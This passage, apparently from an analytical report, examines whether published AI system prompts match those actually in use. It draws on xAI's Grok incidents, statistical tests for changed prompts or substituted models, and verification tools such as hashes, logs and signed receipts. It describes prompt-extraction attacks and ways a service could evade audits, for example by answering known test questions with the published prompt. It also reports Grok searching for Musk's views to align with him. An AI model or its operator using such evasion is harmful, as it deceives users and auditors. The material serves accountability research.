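| Grok brings up "white genocide", May 2025 | No, according to xAI | Users, within hours | Behaviour |
| New lines on media bias and politically incorrect claims, July 2025 | Apparently | Journalists, within about a day | Publication |
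| Old instructions added to Grok's prompt, July 2025 | Unintended, according to xAI | Users and xAI staff, within hours | Behaviour |
| Grok's rules on sexual content, January 2026 | Apparently | A journalist, about two months after the last update | Behaviour, which led her to the published rules |
| Goblin rule in Codex, April 2026 | Yes, according to OpenAI | Users; speed unclear | Publication, though users already knew of the habit |
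| Claude's new rules on characters and drugs, September 2026 | Apparently | Willison; speed unclear | Publication |

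## Testing whether the published prompt is the one in use

On 8 July 2025, the Grok prompt in xAI's public repository was shorter than the one the bot on X was using. To catch such a mismatch, outsiders can ask the model to repeat its instructions, or they can compare its answers with those of the same model running on the published prompt.

### What an extracted prompt can show

Models often reveal parts of their system prompts that they were told to protect. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, put a random 16-character code in the system prompts of 363 models and told each model to keep it secret. An AI agent steered by a researcher then tried to persuade the models to reveal the code, and succeeded with 296 of them, about 82%. The researchers discarded 17 models and had not finished testing the other 50, so the final share may be higher.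 They also cite a 2025 study by Ogundoyin and colleagues, which found that 92.2% of 14,904 custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions) were vulnerable to prompt extraction.

These figures don't measure how accurately a model copies a whole prompt. A model that repeats a short code correctly might still shorten or embellish a long prompt. Serpa and colleagues could check each leak character by character because they knew the code, but someone who extracts several thousand words from Claude or Grok has no original to check them against.

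Outsiders therefore ask the model for its instructions several times, each in a fresh conversation. Invented instructions would probably differ between conversations, at least in the details, so if the same long passage comes back word for word, the model is probably copying it from somewhere. Willison relied on this when he extracted the instructions for ChatGPT's study mode. The evidence is stronger if the requests are worded differently, because a model may give the same invented answer each time it gets the same question.

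But agreement doesn't show whether the model copied the text from its system prompt, a web page it has just found, or something it memorised in training. This matters most when the extracted text matches the published prompt. Published prompts are on the web and may be in the training data of later models, so a model could recite one while following different instructions.

Outsiders can learn more from a discrepancy. If ten users of Larch's assistant turn web search off and all get the same sentence about Fenwick Mutual, and that sentence appears nowhere in public, it most likely came from the system prompt.

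Repeated attempts also can't reveal something the model leaves out every time. Larch's employee could add a second sentence telling the assistant to omit both sentences whenever someone asks for its prompt. Every attempt would then produce text that matches the published version. Refusals are even less informative. A model may refuse because of its prompt or because of its training, and neither reason shows whether the published prompt is in use.

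### The Grok 4 Heavy confusion

In July 2025 a user asked Grok 4 Heavy for its system prompt. Heavy, a version of Grok 4 that spends longer on each answer, was then available only on a $300-a-month plan. Heavy replied that it could not show the prompt. The user asked whether this was because the prompt contained explicit instructions not to reveal it, and Heavy answered "Yes".

The user wanted to stay anonymous, so the AI researcher Jeremy Howard passed on the report, and Willison wrote about it. Heavy sometimes began to print parts of the prompt before something stopped it. The blocking looked like a change of policy, since regular Grok 4 would reveal its prompt and Babuschkin had said that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected.

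Willison soon added two corrections. First, the apparent refusal might be a display bug. Grok's prompt seemed to contain XML tags (labels in angle brackets that mark off sections of a text), and the chat page failed to show them properly. When another user asked for the text in a form the page could display, Heavy produced what looked like a system prompt. Second, Heavy might have found regular Grok 4's prompt through a web search and repeated it. Willison thought it impossible to tell, because Heavy reveals so little about how it reaches an answer.

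A few screenshots could therefore be explained by a secrecy instruction, a faulty web page or copied text. Heavy's "Yes" doesn't show which explanation is correct, because the question had suggested one.

The text that Heavy eventually produced introduces the model as "Grok, a curious AI". *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) reproduces a published Grok 4 prompt from the same summer, and that prompt opens by calling the model Grok 4. Heavy was therefore probably not copying that version, though it could have found an older Grok prompt online.

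### Comparing two sets of answers

A tester can compare answers statistically instead of asking the model about itself. The tester runs the same model through its API with the published prompt and collects answers to a fixed set of questions. The tester then asks the live product the same questions and checks whether the two sets of answers differ more than chance would explain.

Levin and colleagues (2025) proposed a test of this kind in *Has My System Prompt Been Used?*. They wanted to help companies find out whether someone else was using their prompt without permission, but the same method can compare a published prompt with a live product. Kröger and Barkett set out the steps:

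1. Choose a set of questions and collect k answers to each one from both sources.
2. Convert every answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that a smaller model calculates so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. Average the embeddings from each source to get two lists, μ₁ and μ₂.
4. Calculate the cosine similarity of the two averages:

s = (μ₁ · μ₂) / (‖μ₁‖ ‖μ₂‖)

The value of s is 1 when the two averages point in the same direction, and it falls as they diverge. It is usually slightly below 1 even when the prompts are identical, because a model words its answers differently each time.

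A permutation test shows how much of a shortfall is normal. For each question, the software pools the 2k answers, shuffles them and deals them into two new groups of k. It then recalculates the similarity for the whole set, and repeats the process many times. If both sources use the same prompt, the labels "live" and "API" are arbitrary, and the real grouping should look like any of the shuffled ones. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a similarity as low as the real one, or lower:

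p-value = (number of shuffles with similarity ≤ s) / (total number of shuffles)

If 12 of 1,000 shuffles produce a difference at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is 0.012. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the tester would conclude that the prompts differ. A p-value above the threshold means only that the test found too little evidence of a difference. It doesn't confirm that the prompts match, which is what a reader of the published prompt wants to know.

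Kröger and Barkett used the method to look for ideological steering. For each experiment, they had GPT-4o write five open questions, such as what role religious leaders should play in a crisis. They collected one batch of answers, then a second with either the same system prompt or an altered one. The first two experiments below used GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the third used Grok 4.

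| What the altered prompt favoured | Comparisons with a change | Changes missed | Comparisons without a change | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A religious or secular worldview | 231 | 9 | 69 | 3 |
| A conspiracy theory or political controversy, without mentioning it | 186 | 1 | 114 | 2 |
| Conservative Christian values, in Grok 4's published prompt | 37 | 0 | 13 | 0 |

The second experiment is the most impressive because the questions were about general political issues and the prompts told the models not to reveal their sympathies. Overall, the test missed about 2% of the changes and raised a false alarm in under 3% of the comparisons where nothing had changed.

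But the conditions were favourable. In the first two experiments the neutral prompt was a single sentence, so the added bias made up much of the altered prompt. The Grok experiment used a realistic prompt but only one altered version of it, with changes in several places. The researchers also chose the system prompt on both sides of every comparison, whereas someone testing a live product controls only the API side.

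### Lessons from tests for substituted models

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) studied the related problem of whether a company that sells access to a model is supplying the one it advertises. They treated this as a comparison of two samples of text, and their best test compared answers character by character or token by token rather than by meaning. With an average of ten answers per question, it had a median *power* (the chance of detecting a difference that exists) of 77.4% against changes such as compressed weights. In summer 2024 they tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that did not fit the weights Meta had released.

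Such tests have since become very cheap. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, repeatedly ask a model to choose from a short list of options, such as numbers or colours, and count its choices. Models pick some options more often than others even when they are supposed to choose at random, and the pattern differs between models. The researchers asked five such questions 50 times each. For the four models whose costs they studied, this gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time and cost less than five US cents per test.

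The most useful results for someone checking a prompt are false alarms in which a test meant to detect a different model reacted to a changed prompt instead. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) kept the weights of five small open models fixed and varied only the system message. The test by Gao and colleagues still reported a different model in 10 of 15 trials. For three of the five models, a system message consisting of one blank space was enough to cause a false alarm.

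Wang and colleagues' test instead measures which tool a model picks when several would do the same job, such as three ways to create a calendar entry. It raised a false alarm in only 1 of the 15 trials and distinguished all 630 pairs of different models. Using both kinds of test could therefore help narrow down a cause. If the wording of the answers has shifted but the choice of tools hasn't, a changed prompt is more likely than a changed model. This is only a hint, because a long enough addition to the prompt can also affect the choice of tools.

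Wang and colleagues also used a simpler check for hidden text, comparing the number of tokens an API service reported for each request with their own count of what they had sent. Of 75 services, 44% departed from the model's official format, and some of these were adding hidden system prompts. This comparison could reveal that someone had added a sentence about Fenwick Mutual, but not its wording. Users of ordinary chat products usually don't see a token count, so they can't make the comparison.

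A tester can also compare a service's current outputs with its earlier ones. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, do this with inputs for which two possible first tokens are almost tied. They set the *temperature*, which controls the randomness of the model's choices, as low as it will go. Most inputs then produce the same token every time, even after a slight change to the model, but when two tokens are almost tied, a tiny change can make the model favour one of them. The researchers tested the method on 131 API services and report that it costs a thirtieth as much as comparable methods. It suits APIs better than chat products, where users generally can't set the temperature, and it doesn't identify the cause of a change.

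### How many queries a test needs

Suppose a change visibly affects a share p of the relevant answers, and a tester sends n independent queries. Each query has a probability of 1 − p of missing the change, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one affected answer, this probability must be no more than 0.05, which gives:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The table also shows how fast the queries would have to go out to catch an edit that lasted four hours, like the one at Larch.

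| Share of answers affected | Queries needed | One query every |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 8 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 48 seconds |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5 seconds |

If the tester sends 299 queries and sees nothing wrong, they can be 95% confident that any change affects less than 1% of answers to questions of that kind. The result applies only to the period of the test, and only if the assumptions hold.

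One assumption is that the queries are independent. Companies sometimes try out a change on a fraction of their users, and every query from one account then gets the same version. If the change reaches a tenth of accounts, a tester with one account has a 90% chance of missing it, no matter how many questions they ask. They would need 29 randomly chosen accounts for a 95% chance that at least one receives the change.

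The formula also assumes that the tester can recognise an affected answer. Chauvin and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude's answers in 2025 and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. At that rate, 18 independent requests would have given a 95% chance of receiving an affected answer, yet the bugs went undetected for weeks. People must have received many degraded answers without knowing it, because a degraded answer can look like an ordinary bad one.

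Tests on mixed traffic have the same difficulty. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports a test for cases where a substitute model handles 10% of requests. With 200 queries, the test detected the main substitute between 33% and 100% of the time, depending on the models and the test setting. A sample of that size would contain about 20 answers from the substitute, so the hard part was recognising them.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) illustrates how weak the evidence from one answer can be. When the substitute model was new to its software, one of its checks flagged 19% of the substitute's answers as foreign, along with 4% of the genuine model's.

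When no single answer is conclusive, the tester has to compare rates, which takes far more data. If Larch's assistant already recommended Fenwick Mutual in 5% of its insurance answers and the employee's edit raised this to 6%, the edit would still change only 1% of the answers. But the tester would need roughly 11,000 answers from the live product and another 11,000 from the API to have a 95% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level.

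### Why an honest company can fail the test

Someone who wants to check Claude could copy the core prompt from Anthropic's archive into the API and compare the answers with those on Claude's website. The two sets would very probably differ even if Anthropic had been truthful, because the live product adds unpublished text to the prompt. Even small differences can matter, since one test of this kind has flagged a difference of a single space.

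The API side may also contain extra text, since OpenAI and xAI have both added their own instructions there. Even if the text is identical, the two sides might use different settings. Miao and colleagues found that changing a model's configuration could produce a mismatch in their test even when the model was the same. They point out that a test based only on answers can't distinguish a substituted model from an added tool or some other change in the service.

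Kröger and Barkett report that Levin and colleagues found that even typing errors in a system prompt can produce detectable differences. Fixing a misspelling could therefore trigger the same alarm as adding a political instruction.

Chance also produces false alarms. A tester who runs the comparison once a day with a significance threshold of 0.05 should expect about 18 a year even if nothing changes. A stricter threshold would reduce the number, but the test would then miss more small changes.

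Comparing the live product's answers with its earlier ones partly removes the problem of unpublished text, because text that stays the same affects both sets equally. The tester will also detect routine updates, and can check the published revision history for a change on the same date. A change in the answers with no matching entry would justify asking the company what happened. It wouldn't prove that anyone had tampered with the prompt, since new weights or a different reasoning setting can also change the answers.

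A less formal check is to see whether the model follows an unusual rule in the published prompt, as Willison did with the birthday banner. Following the rule is stronger evidence that the prompt is in use than breaking it is that the prompt isn't, because models often fail to follow their developers' instructions.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested models against their developers' published guidelines, using each developer's own models as judges. The average scores were 82% for Anthropic, 76% for OpenAI and 64% for Google. These were older models, and the guidelines were not system prompts. The judges were also sometimes too literal, marking models down for explaining how to perform CPR because the rule called for generic advice. But the scores are low enough that one broken rule is weak evidence of which prompt is in use.

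### Why a narrow change can escape

The sentence about Fenwick Mutual takes effect only when someone asks about home insurance. A tester could ask each of the five political questions that Kröger and Barkett used a thousand times and never find it, because p is zero for those questions. Sampling from everyday conversations would also be impractical. If one conversation in 5,000 is about home insurance, the formula gives about 15,000 queries. A tester who already suspected the subject could find the change with a handful of questions. Ordinary users ask about far more subjects than any fixed list covers, which helps to explain why they were the first to notice several of Grok's failures.

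Some questions also reveal a prompt's influence much better than others. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, collected 288,000 responses from four families of models. On average, the choice of system prompt explained 24.4% of the variation in the measured similarity of the answers. The figure was 42.9% for mathematics problems that a model works through step by step, but only 1.7% for a broad knowledge test, because most of the test's questions have a standard answer that the model gives whatever its prompt.

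Chen and colleagues improved their results by choosing in advance the questions on which two known prompts produced the most different answers. This helps more when the tester can guess roughly what an edit is about.

The method is designed to catch stolen prompts, so it treats a paraphrase as the same prompt. A prompt with one added sentence might well pass as a match.

Deliberate disguise can also prevent detection. On one task with short answers, adding a sentence that asked for a formal tone lowered the researchers' detection score from 0.978 to 0.547, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The same sentence barely affected detection on the broad knowledge test.

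A test can also miss a change because of what it measures. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) notes that a permutation test on embeddings detects only differences that appear in the similarity scores. If an edit made Larch's assistant replace one insurer's name with another in otherwise identical advice, the scores might barely move. Counting how often each insurer appears would show the change, but the tester would have to think of doing that.

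An edit that reaches only some conversations is even harder to detect. In one experiment by Wang and colleagues, a service that secretly replaced GPT-4o with the cheaper GPT-4o mini escaped detection once it used the real model for half of its requests. A company trying to cheat could also watch for repeated test questions and answer those with the published prompt. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping some questions private and replacing them regularly. An employee acting alone would probably find it much harder to set up this kind of evasion than to add a sentence to the prompt.

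In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) regard evidence from ordinary answers as brittle for similar reasons. They propose hiding a statistical pattern in the summaries that some models give of their reasoning, so that an auditor with a secret key can check which model wrote them. This works only if the company cooperates, and the pattern identifies the model rather than its system prompt.

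## Whether publication can show who made a change

Suppose a tester proves that Larch's assistant was running with the Fenwick sentence on a day when the public prompt didn't contain it. Larch says an employee added the sentence without permission. The tester's evidence can't confirm this, because it shows that the sentence was there but not who added it or whether they had permission. At least three other explanations fit the same facts.

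### Four explanations for a harmful change

Larch says the employee acted alone, and that may be true. Someone with access to the prompt, perhaps with a friend at Fenwick Mutual, could have added the sentence without telling anyone.

Larch's management may instead have approved the sentence and disowned it when customers complained. The approval could have been a signed form or a passing remark, and the employee Larch now blames may be the one who typed the sentence.

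Larch may also have approved a change that had an effect nobody intended. Perhaps users had complained about vague advice, so Larch told the assistant to recommend a single insurer, and the model kept naming Fenwick Mutual. In a real case, Anthropic limited the length of Claude Code's messages and unintentionally made the tool worse at coding.

Finally, a software fault may have added the sentence. Larch might have ended a sponsorship deal last year but left the text in its code, where an unrelated update switched it back on. xAI gave a similar explanation for Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025.

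The explanations can overlap, since an employee who acts alone may be guessing what the boss wants. But they call for different remedies. Tighter access controls help against a lone employee, and better testing helps against faults and unforeseen effects. Neither helps much against managers who approve an edit and later lie about it.

### Two ways to produce the public copy

What outsiders see depends on where the public copy comes from. At many software companies, one employee proposes a change to a set of source files and another approves it before it goes live. Larch could publish its prompt automatically from those files. If the employee skips review and edits the prompt directly on the servers at 2 p.m., neither the reviewed files nor the public copy changes. The only outward sign is a mismatch between the public copy and the served prompt, which outsiders would have to find by questioning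 the assistant before the employee deletes the sentence at 6 p.m.

Larch could instead copy the prompt from the running system. The Fenwick sentence would then appear in the published prompt soon after 2 p.m. and disappear soon after 6 p.m., and the revision history would keep both changes. People could see the changes without running a test, but the diff would look the same as one for an approved edit.

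| What happened | Public copy comes from the reviewed source | Public copy comes from the running system |
|---|---|---|
| An employee skips review | No change, but a mismatch with the served prompt | The sentence appears, then disappears |
| Management approves the sentence, then disowns it | An ordinary change if it went through review; otherwise no change and a mismatch | The sentence appears, then disappears |
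| An approved change has unforeseen effects | An ordinary change, followed by bad answers | The same |
| A software fault adds text | No change, but a mismatch | The text appears, if Larch copies the prompt after the fault has acted |

A manager who expects trouble can tell an engineer to skip review, and both methods then produce the same record as if the engineer had acted alone. If the sentence did go through review, it would appear in a public copy of the reviewed source, and Larch could no longer call it unauthorized by claiming that someone had bypassed the process. Larch could still say that the reviewer had approved the edit without reading it properly.

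Larch could also publish both copies. If a sentence appeared in the running copy but never in the reviewed one, anyone who compared them could see that it had reached users without review. Outsiders would still have to trust Larch to make both copies honestly, and they wouldn't know whether an employee, a manager or a fault was responsible.

The point at which Larch copies the running prompt also matters. In July 2025, according to xAI, software added old instructions to Grok's prompt before the bot answered. A copy of the template alone would have missed them, so Larch would have to record the finished text just before it goes to the model.

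xAI used neither method in 2025, since its staff updated the repository by hand, as Willison found. When a line was missing from the public copy, an employee might have bypassed review, a fault might have added the line, or nobody might have got round to posting it.

### Names and dates on commits

Without a valid signature, the names on a commit in a public Git history do not prove who made the change. Git records an author, who wrote the change, and a committer, who entered it into the history. ramimac.me's *GitHub Commit Autopsy* explains that both names come from settings on the user's own computer, which anyone can set to any value. Its example commit gives the name and email address of the programmer Guillermo Rauch in both fields, but it has no valid signature, so anyone could have made it.

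A cryptographic signature is better evidence, because only someone with the right private key should be able to produce it. GitHub checks signatures and marks valid ones as verified. But ordinary work can remove signatures, so a missing one is a poor reason for suspicion. For example, when changes are merged with the common "rebase and merge" method, GitHub creates a modified version of each commit, which it can't sign for the committer because it doesn't have their private key.

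Even a valid signature identifies only the key that signed the public commit, and the employee who typed the Fenwick sentence into Larch's internal system may not have a GitHub account. Larch's internal access log would help an investigator more because it would identify the account that made the edit, but it would not show who asked for the edit.

Git also accepts any date, as the backdated history of Claude's prompts showed. Signing a commit protects its date from later alteration but doesn't verify that the date is true. iter.ca's *Forging signed commits on GitHub* shows a signed commit dated 31 December 2029, which is still three years away. A bug in GitHub had made it possible to obtain the signature.

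An accurate commit date shows when someone made the commit, which may be hours before or after the prompt in use changed. A company may also release a new prompt to some users before others. xAI's public commit of 6 July 2025 therefore can't show whether Grok was already using the new lines when it repeated a stereotype about Hollywood earlier that weekend.

A company's own statement can be imprecise too. xAI said the May edit was made at about 3:15 a.m. "PST" (Pacific Standard Time), but California was on daylight time in May. Gizmodo read this as local time, which is probably what xAI meant. If xAI meant standard time, the edit was made at about 4:15 a.m. local time. An investigator would need to know which time was right to match the edit against access logs.

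A repository's first commit is an especially poor guide to authorship, because it can contain months of work by many people under the name of whoever uploaded it. An anonymous Hacker News comment, carried on the mirror site frontpage, complained that xAI's repository had only one commit five days after it opened. The comment is weak evidence because it is anonymous, but a company that restored its old prompt and then published it would probably start with a single commit.

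Outsiders can at least detect later tampering by keeping copies. Git calculates each commit's identifier from its contents, including the names, the dates and the identifier of the commit before it. If xAI changed an old commit, the identifiers of that commit and all later ones would no longer match those in a saved copy. Matching identifiers would show only that the record had not changed since the copy was made, so it could still contain mistakes or false statements that were there from the start.

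### How much the evidence should change a reader's mind

Bayes' rule gives a way to compare a clean prompt with better evidence. In the form that uses odds, it is:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the story is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

The numbers in this illustrative example are invented. Larch says that an employee acted alone, and a reader thinks this is as likely to be true as false. Larch then publishes its current prompt, which doesn't mention Fenwick Mutual. If the story is true, the probability that Larch would publish a clean prompt is, say, 95%. If management ordered the sentence about Fenwick Mutual, Larch would remove it before publishing, so the probability is again about 95%. Because the probability is about the same either way, the reader's odds stay even.

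Next, an independent investigator examines the access records and reports that they support Larch's story. Suppose the chance of such a report is 72% if the story is true and 8% if it is false. The report is nine times likelier if the story is true, so the odds rise to 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. Readers who started out more or less trusting would end up in different places:

| Belief in Larch's story at first | After the clean prompt | After the investigator's report |
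|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 69% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 80% | 80% | 97% |

The result depends heavily on the 8%. If a manager gave the order in person and the investigator checked only the access log, the log would contain the employee's user account and no approval, just as if the employee had acted alone. The report would be almost as likely under either explanation, so the ratio would be close to 1. To justify a ratio of nine, the investigator has to look where an order would leave traces, for example by reading messages and interviewing the employee.

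The investigator's independence matters for the same reason. If Larch chose which records to release, it could probably find some that supported its story even if the story were false. If the chance of that were 48% rather than 8%, the ratio would be only 1.5, and a 50% probability would rise to 60%.

A refusal to release any records is weak evidence of dishonesty, because an honest company may have legal or privacy reasons to refuse. If an honest Larch would open its records 30% of the time and a dishonest one 10% of the time, a refusal would lower the probability that Larch is honest from 50% to about 44%.

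### xAI's three accounts

xAI blamed an unnamed employee in February 2025, an unidentified person in May and a software update in July. The prompt it published after the May incident is the clean prompt of the example. xAI had every reason to publish a harmless text whether an employee had acted alone or a manager had given an order. It should therefore leave readers about as trusting or suspicious as they were before.

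The sceptics rely mainly on motive. The February edit protected Musk and Trump from criticism, and the May edit promoted a claim that Musk had been spreading, a day after Grok contradicted a post he had shared. The AI Futures Project reported that people asked why one company had so many rogue-employee incidents. The February explanation was also convenient for xAI because it blamed the culture of OpenAI, and Musk was openly feuding with OpenAI's executives, as Nolan noted.

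Gizmodo also cited a precedent from 2023, which Platformer had first reported. After a post by President Biden about the Super Bowl received 29 million impressions and Musk's received 9 million, Musk flew back to Twitter's headquarters and demanded changes to its algorithm. Users then saw a very large number of his posts.

The New York Times analysis of Grok's prompts produced a closer parallel. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* reports that Grok called misinformation the biggest threat to Western civilization. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it. By the next morning Grok named low fertility rates instead, a subject Musk often raises. This is fairly good evidence that xAI adjusted Grok to suit him, but he had complained publicly. The episode doesn't show that he ordered an edit that his company then called unauthorized.

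The argument from motive also does little to show whether Musk ordered the edit. Gizmodo conceded that xAI workers might have seen Grok correct Musk and decided to bias it in his favour. An eager employee could have added the same sentence on the same day as someone following Musk's order, so its subject and timing hardly help to show which happened. They do make it less likely that the edit had nothing to do with Musk's views.

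The time of the May edit doesn't help much in identifying who made it either. Some people joked that only Musk would be working at 3:15 in the morning. Gizmodo pointed out that he was in the Middle East with Trump and that it was early afternoon in Qatar, so he wouldn't have had to stay up late. But an engineer could also have been in another time zone or worked through the night.

Two rogue edits in three months would be less surprising at a company with loose controls than at one with strict controls. Babuschkin's February account implies that one employee could change the prompt of a public chatbot without anyone else's confirmation. In May, xAI wrote that someone had circumvented its "existing code review process", according to VentureBeat. xAI may have introduced the review after February, or the review may have existed all along and failed twice. Either way, weak controls reflect badly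 on xAI but make it easier to believe that rogue employees made the edits.

There are also better reasons to believe the company. In February, Babuschkin flatly denied under his own name that Musk was involved, and colleagues could have exposed the denial if it were false. The May edit was so clumsy that even a brief test would probably have revealed the problem, which suggests a hasty change made outside the normal process. But an executive in a hurry might also have skipped that process, and admitting to a failed review is less damaging to the company than admitting to an order from its leadership.

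In July, xAI gave times and quoted the instructions it blamed, details that others could try to disprove. When it announced its fix for Grok 4's tendency to look up Musk's opinions, it also explained that the model searched for what xAI or Musk had said to "align itself with the company", as Willison reported. A company trying to hide Musk's influence would have had good reason to describe the problem less plainly.

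The July account of the cause is the most credible of the three, since the quoted instructions plausibly explain much of what Grok wrote. But xAI didn't identify who had written the old instructions or who had approved the update that restored them. According to Engadget, xAI said it had removed the old code and restructured the whole system, so a later investigator would need xAI's archived code to reproduce the fault.

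The February account is plausible but depends on one executive's word. The May account is the least informative, because xAI disclosed neither how the change was made nor who made it. The AI Futures Project mentions a suggestion that the instruction came through a peripheral tool rather than the prompt. xAI's statement contradicts this, but if the suggestion were right, a different group of staff might have had access, and publishing the prompt would have been irrelevant.

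An employee acting alone or an informal order could still reasonably explain the changes in both February and May. The published prompts provide little evidence for either explanation over the other, so a reader's view will depend mostly on how much they already trusted xAI.

### Later evidence from Congress, filings and courts

After the July posts, Representatives Don Bacon, Josh Gottheimer and Tom Suozzi wrote to Musk with "grave concern about the internal actions that led to this dark turn", according to *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Sound the Alarm*, from Gottheimer's office. They were right to ask about internal actions. News From The States reported that they also wanted xAI to remove the offensive posts still online.

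The Office of Sen. Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), a separate letter to Musk dated 21 July, said Grok had repeated a neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour. It called xAI's failure to take reasonable precautions reckless. That criticism could be fair whether the cause was a fault, a careless approval or a deliberate edit. Unlike a committee's subpoena, such letters also don't compel a company to answer.

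Company filings may be better evidence, because US securities law can make a company liable for materially false statements in the documents it uses to sell shares. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, describes several investigations of its AI products in its *S-1/A*, an amended registration statement from 2026. Regulators and police in several countries are investigating allegations that people used the products to create sexual images without consent or images of children in sexualized contexts. In February 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry into how Grok on X handles Europeans' personal data. The US Federal Trade Commission is asking xAI and other companies how they evaluated the safety of chatbots that act as companions to children and teenagers. As SpaceX describes them, these inquiries are not about who edited Grok's prompt in 2025.

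Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that Devin Kim, a former AI engineer at xAI, sued the company in a California state court. Kim says he repeatedly told his supervisors that xAI was neglecting safety while developing Grok, and that the company fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety issues to its leaders. If he is right, xAI is more likely to have had weak controls, but weak controls would help to explain a lone employee's edit or a software fault as well as an informal order.

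MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reported on 1 December that the state had sued Musk, xAI, X and SpaceX. The state alleges that Grok made sexual images of real children there and that warnings from staff went unheeded. These allegations, which have not yet been tested in court, concern a different failure from the 2025 prompt edits.

The two lawsuits could nevertheless produce better evidence than xAI's repository. Each side in a US civil case can demand relevant documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. If either case uncovered records of how xAI's staff changed and approved Grok's prompts, those records could help test the February and May accounts, even though neither case is about those edits. However, a judge might decide that prompt changes from early 2025 have too little to do with a dismissal or with generated images, or might keep the documents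 under seal.

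## Ways to tie the published prompt to the running system

Court records might eventually show how xAI's staff changed Grok's prompts. Outsiders could check for such changes much sooner if a developer tied the prompt it publishes to the one its servers use. The simplest way to do this requires a small change to the developer's release software, and the strongest requires special chips.

### Automatic publication and independent copies

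Willison urged xAI to update its repository automatically, so that publication wouldn't depend on someone remembering to do it. At Larch, the program that sends a new prompt to the servers would also publish it. The date of each public version would then be close to the date it took effect.

Automatic publication would reveal the Fenwick sentence only if the software copied the prompt from the running system rather than from the reviewed source files. Larch would also still control the software, so the company could turn off publishing for an afternoon or delete an embarrassing version later.

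Independent copies make later deletion easier to detect. If the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, saved Larch's prompt page on 3 March, Larch couldn't credibly claim that the page read differently that day. The date on the saved copy is better evidence than a date Larch typed into a commit because it comes from the archive.

Saved copies exposed changes to past entries in the public edit log of Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia, where readers suggest edits and the model accepts or rejects them. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, compared the live log with copies made by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The copies listed ten early edits to the entry on the actress Prunella Scales as approved. The live site now lists nine of them as rejected, although the article seems to include their content. Anyone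 who saw only the live log would have had no reason to doubt it. The change was probably innocent. A mass rewrite in March 2026 apparently broke the links between edits and the passages they referred to, and the software then relabelled the edits.

Archived copies can miss short-lived edits. Suppose Larch's page shows only the current prompt and an archive saves it once a day, at a random time. The archive has a one-in-six chance of catching a sentence that stays up for four hours. If it saved the page every hour, it would catch the sentence every time.

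### Hashes and public logs

A cryptographic *hash* lets a company commit to an exact text, even one it isn't ready to publish. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. The same text always produces the same string, and finding two texts that produce the same string should be practically impossible. The table shows how changing one word affects the output of SHA-256, a common hash function.

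| Text | Start of the hash |
|---|---|
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog | d7a8fbb307d78094 |
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy cog | e4c4d8f3bf76b692 |

Anyone who has the text can calculate the hash and compare it with the one the company gave. A plain hash can give away a short secret, though. Someone who suspects that Larch has added a one-sentence recommendation could write the sentence with each of 40 insurers' names and hash all 40 versions. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes the standard remedy, a *commitment*, which mixes a random number ρ into the message m:

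com = Commit(m; ρ)

The commitment reveals nothing about the message, and the company can't later pass off a different message as the one it committed to. To prove what it committed to, the company discloses m and ρ.

Larch could sign a commitment to each prompt and add it to a public *append-only log*, a list that accepts new entries but where nobody can change or remove old ones undetected. Many logs combine their entries' hashes in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until a single hash covers the whole log. A user can then confirm that a log of a million entries contains a particular entry by checking about 20 hashes.

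The operator of a log could still show one version to auditors and another to users. To catch this, people have to compare what they saw. *Fortress* (2026), a design for directories of encryption keys, has users sign the summary the server gave them and pass it to their contacts to expose conflicting versions.

### Receipts

A log entry shows that Larch committed to a text, but not that any server used it. To connect the entry to a conversation, Larch's server could send a signed *receipt* with each answer, containing the time, a hash of the conversation and the hash of the prompt. The user's app would look up the prompt's hash in the log and save the receipt. If the user complained a week later about advice to choose Fenwick Mutual, Larch would have to produce a prompt that matched the hash it had signed.

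*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes signed receipts for model APIs. The server's signature binds a hash of the programmer's request to a hash of the reply. If a trusted service rewrites the prompt along the way, it signs its own receipt linking the old hash to the new one. The programmer can also have the receipt record that a particular field was empty, so that software in between can't fill it in without detection.

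Guan says that AEX doesn't prove the absence of a hidden prompt or identify the model's weights. If Larch were dishonest, it could use a prompt containing the Fenwick sentence and sign the hash of the clean prompt. A company could also sign the wrong hash by accident if it hashed the template instead of the finished text.

### How attestation works

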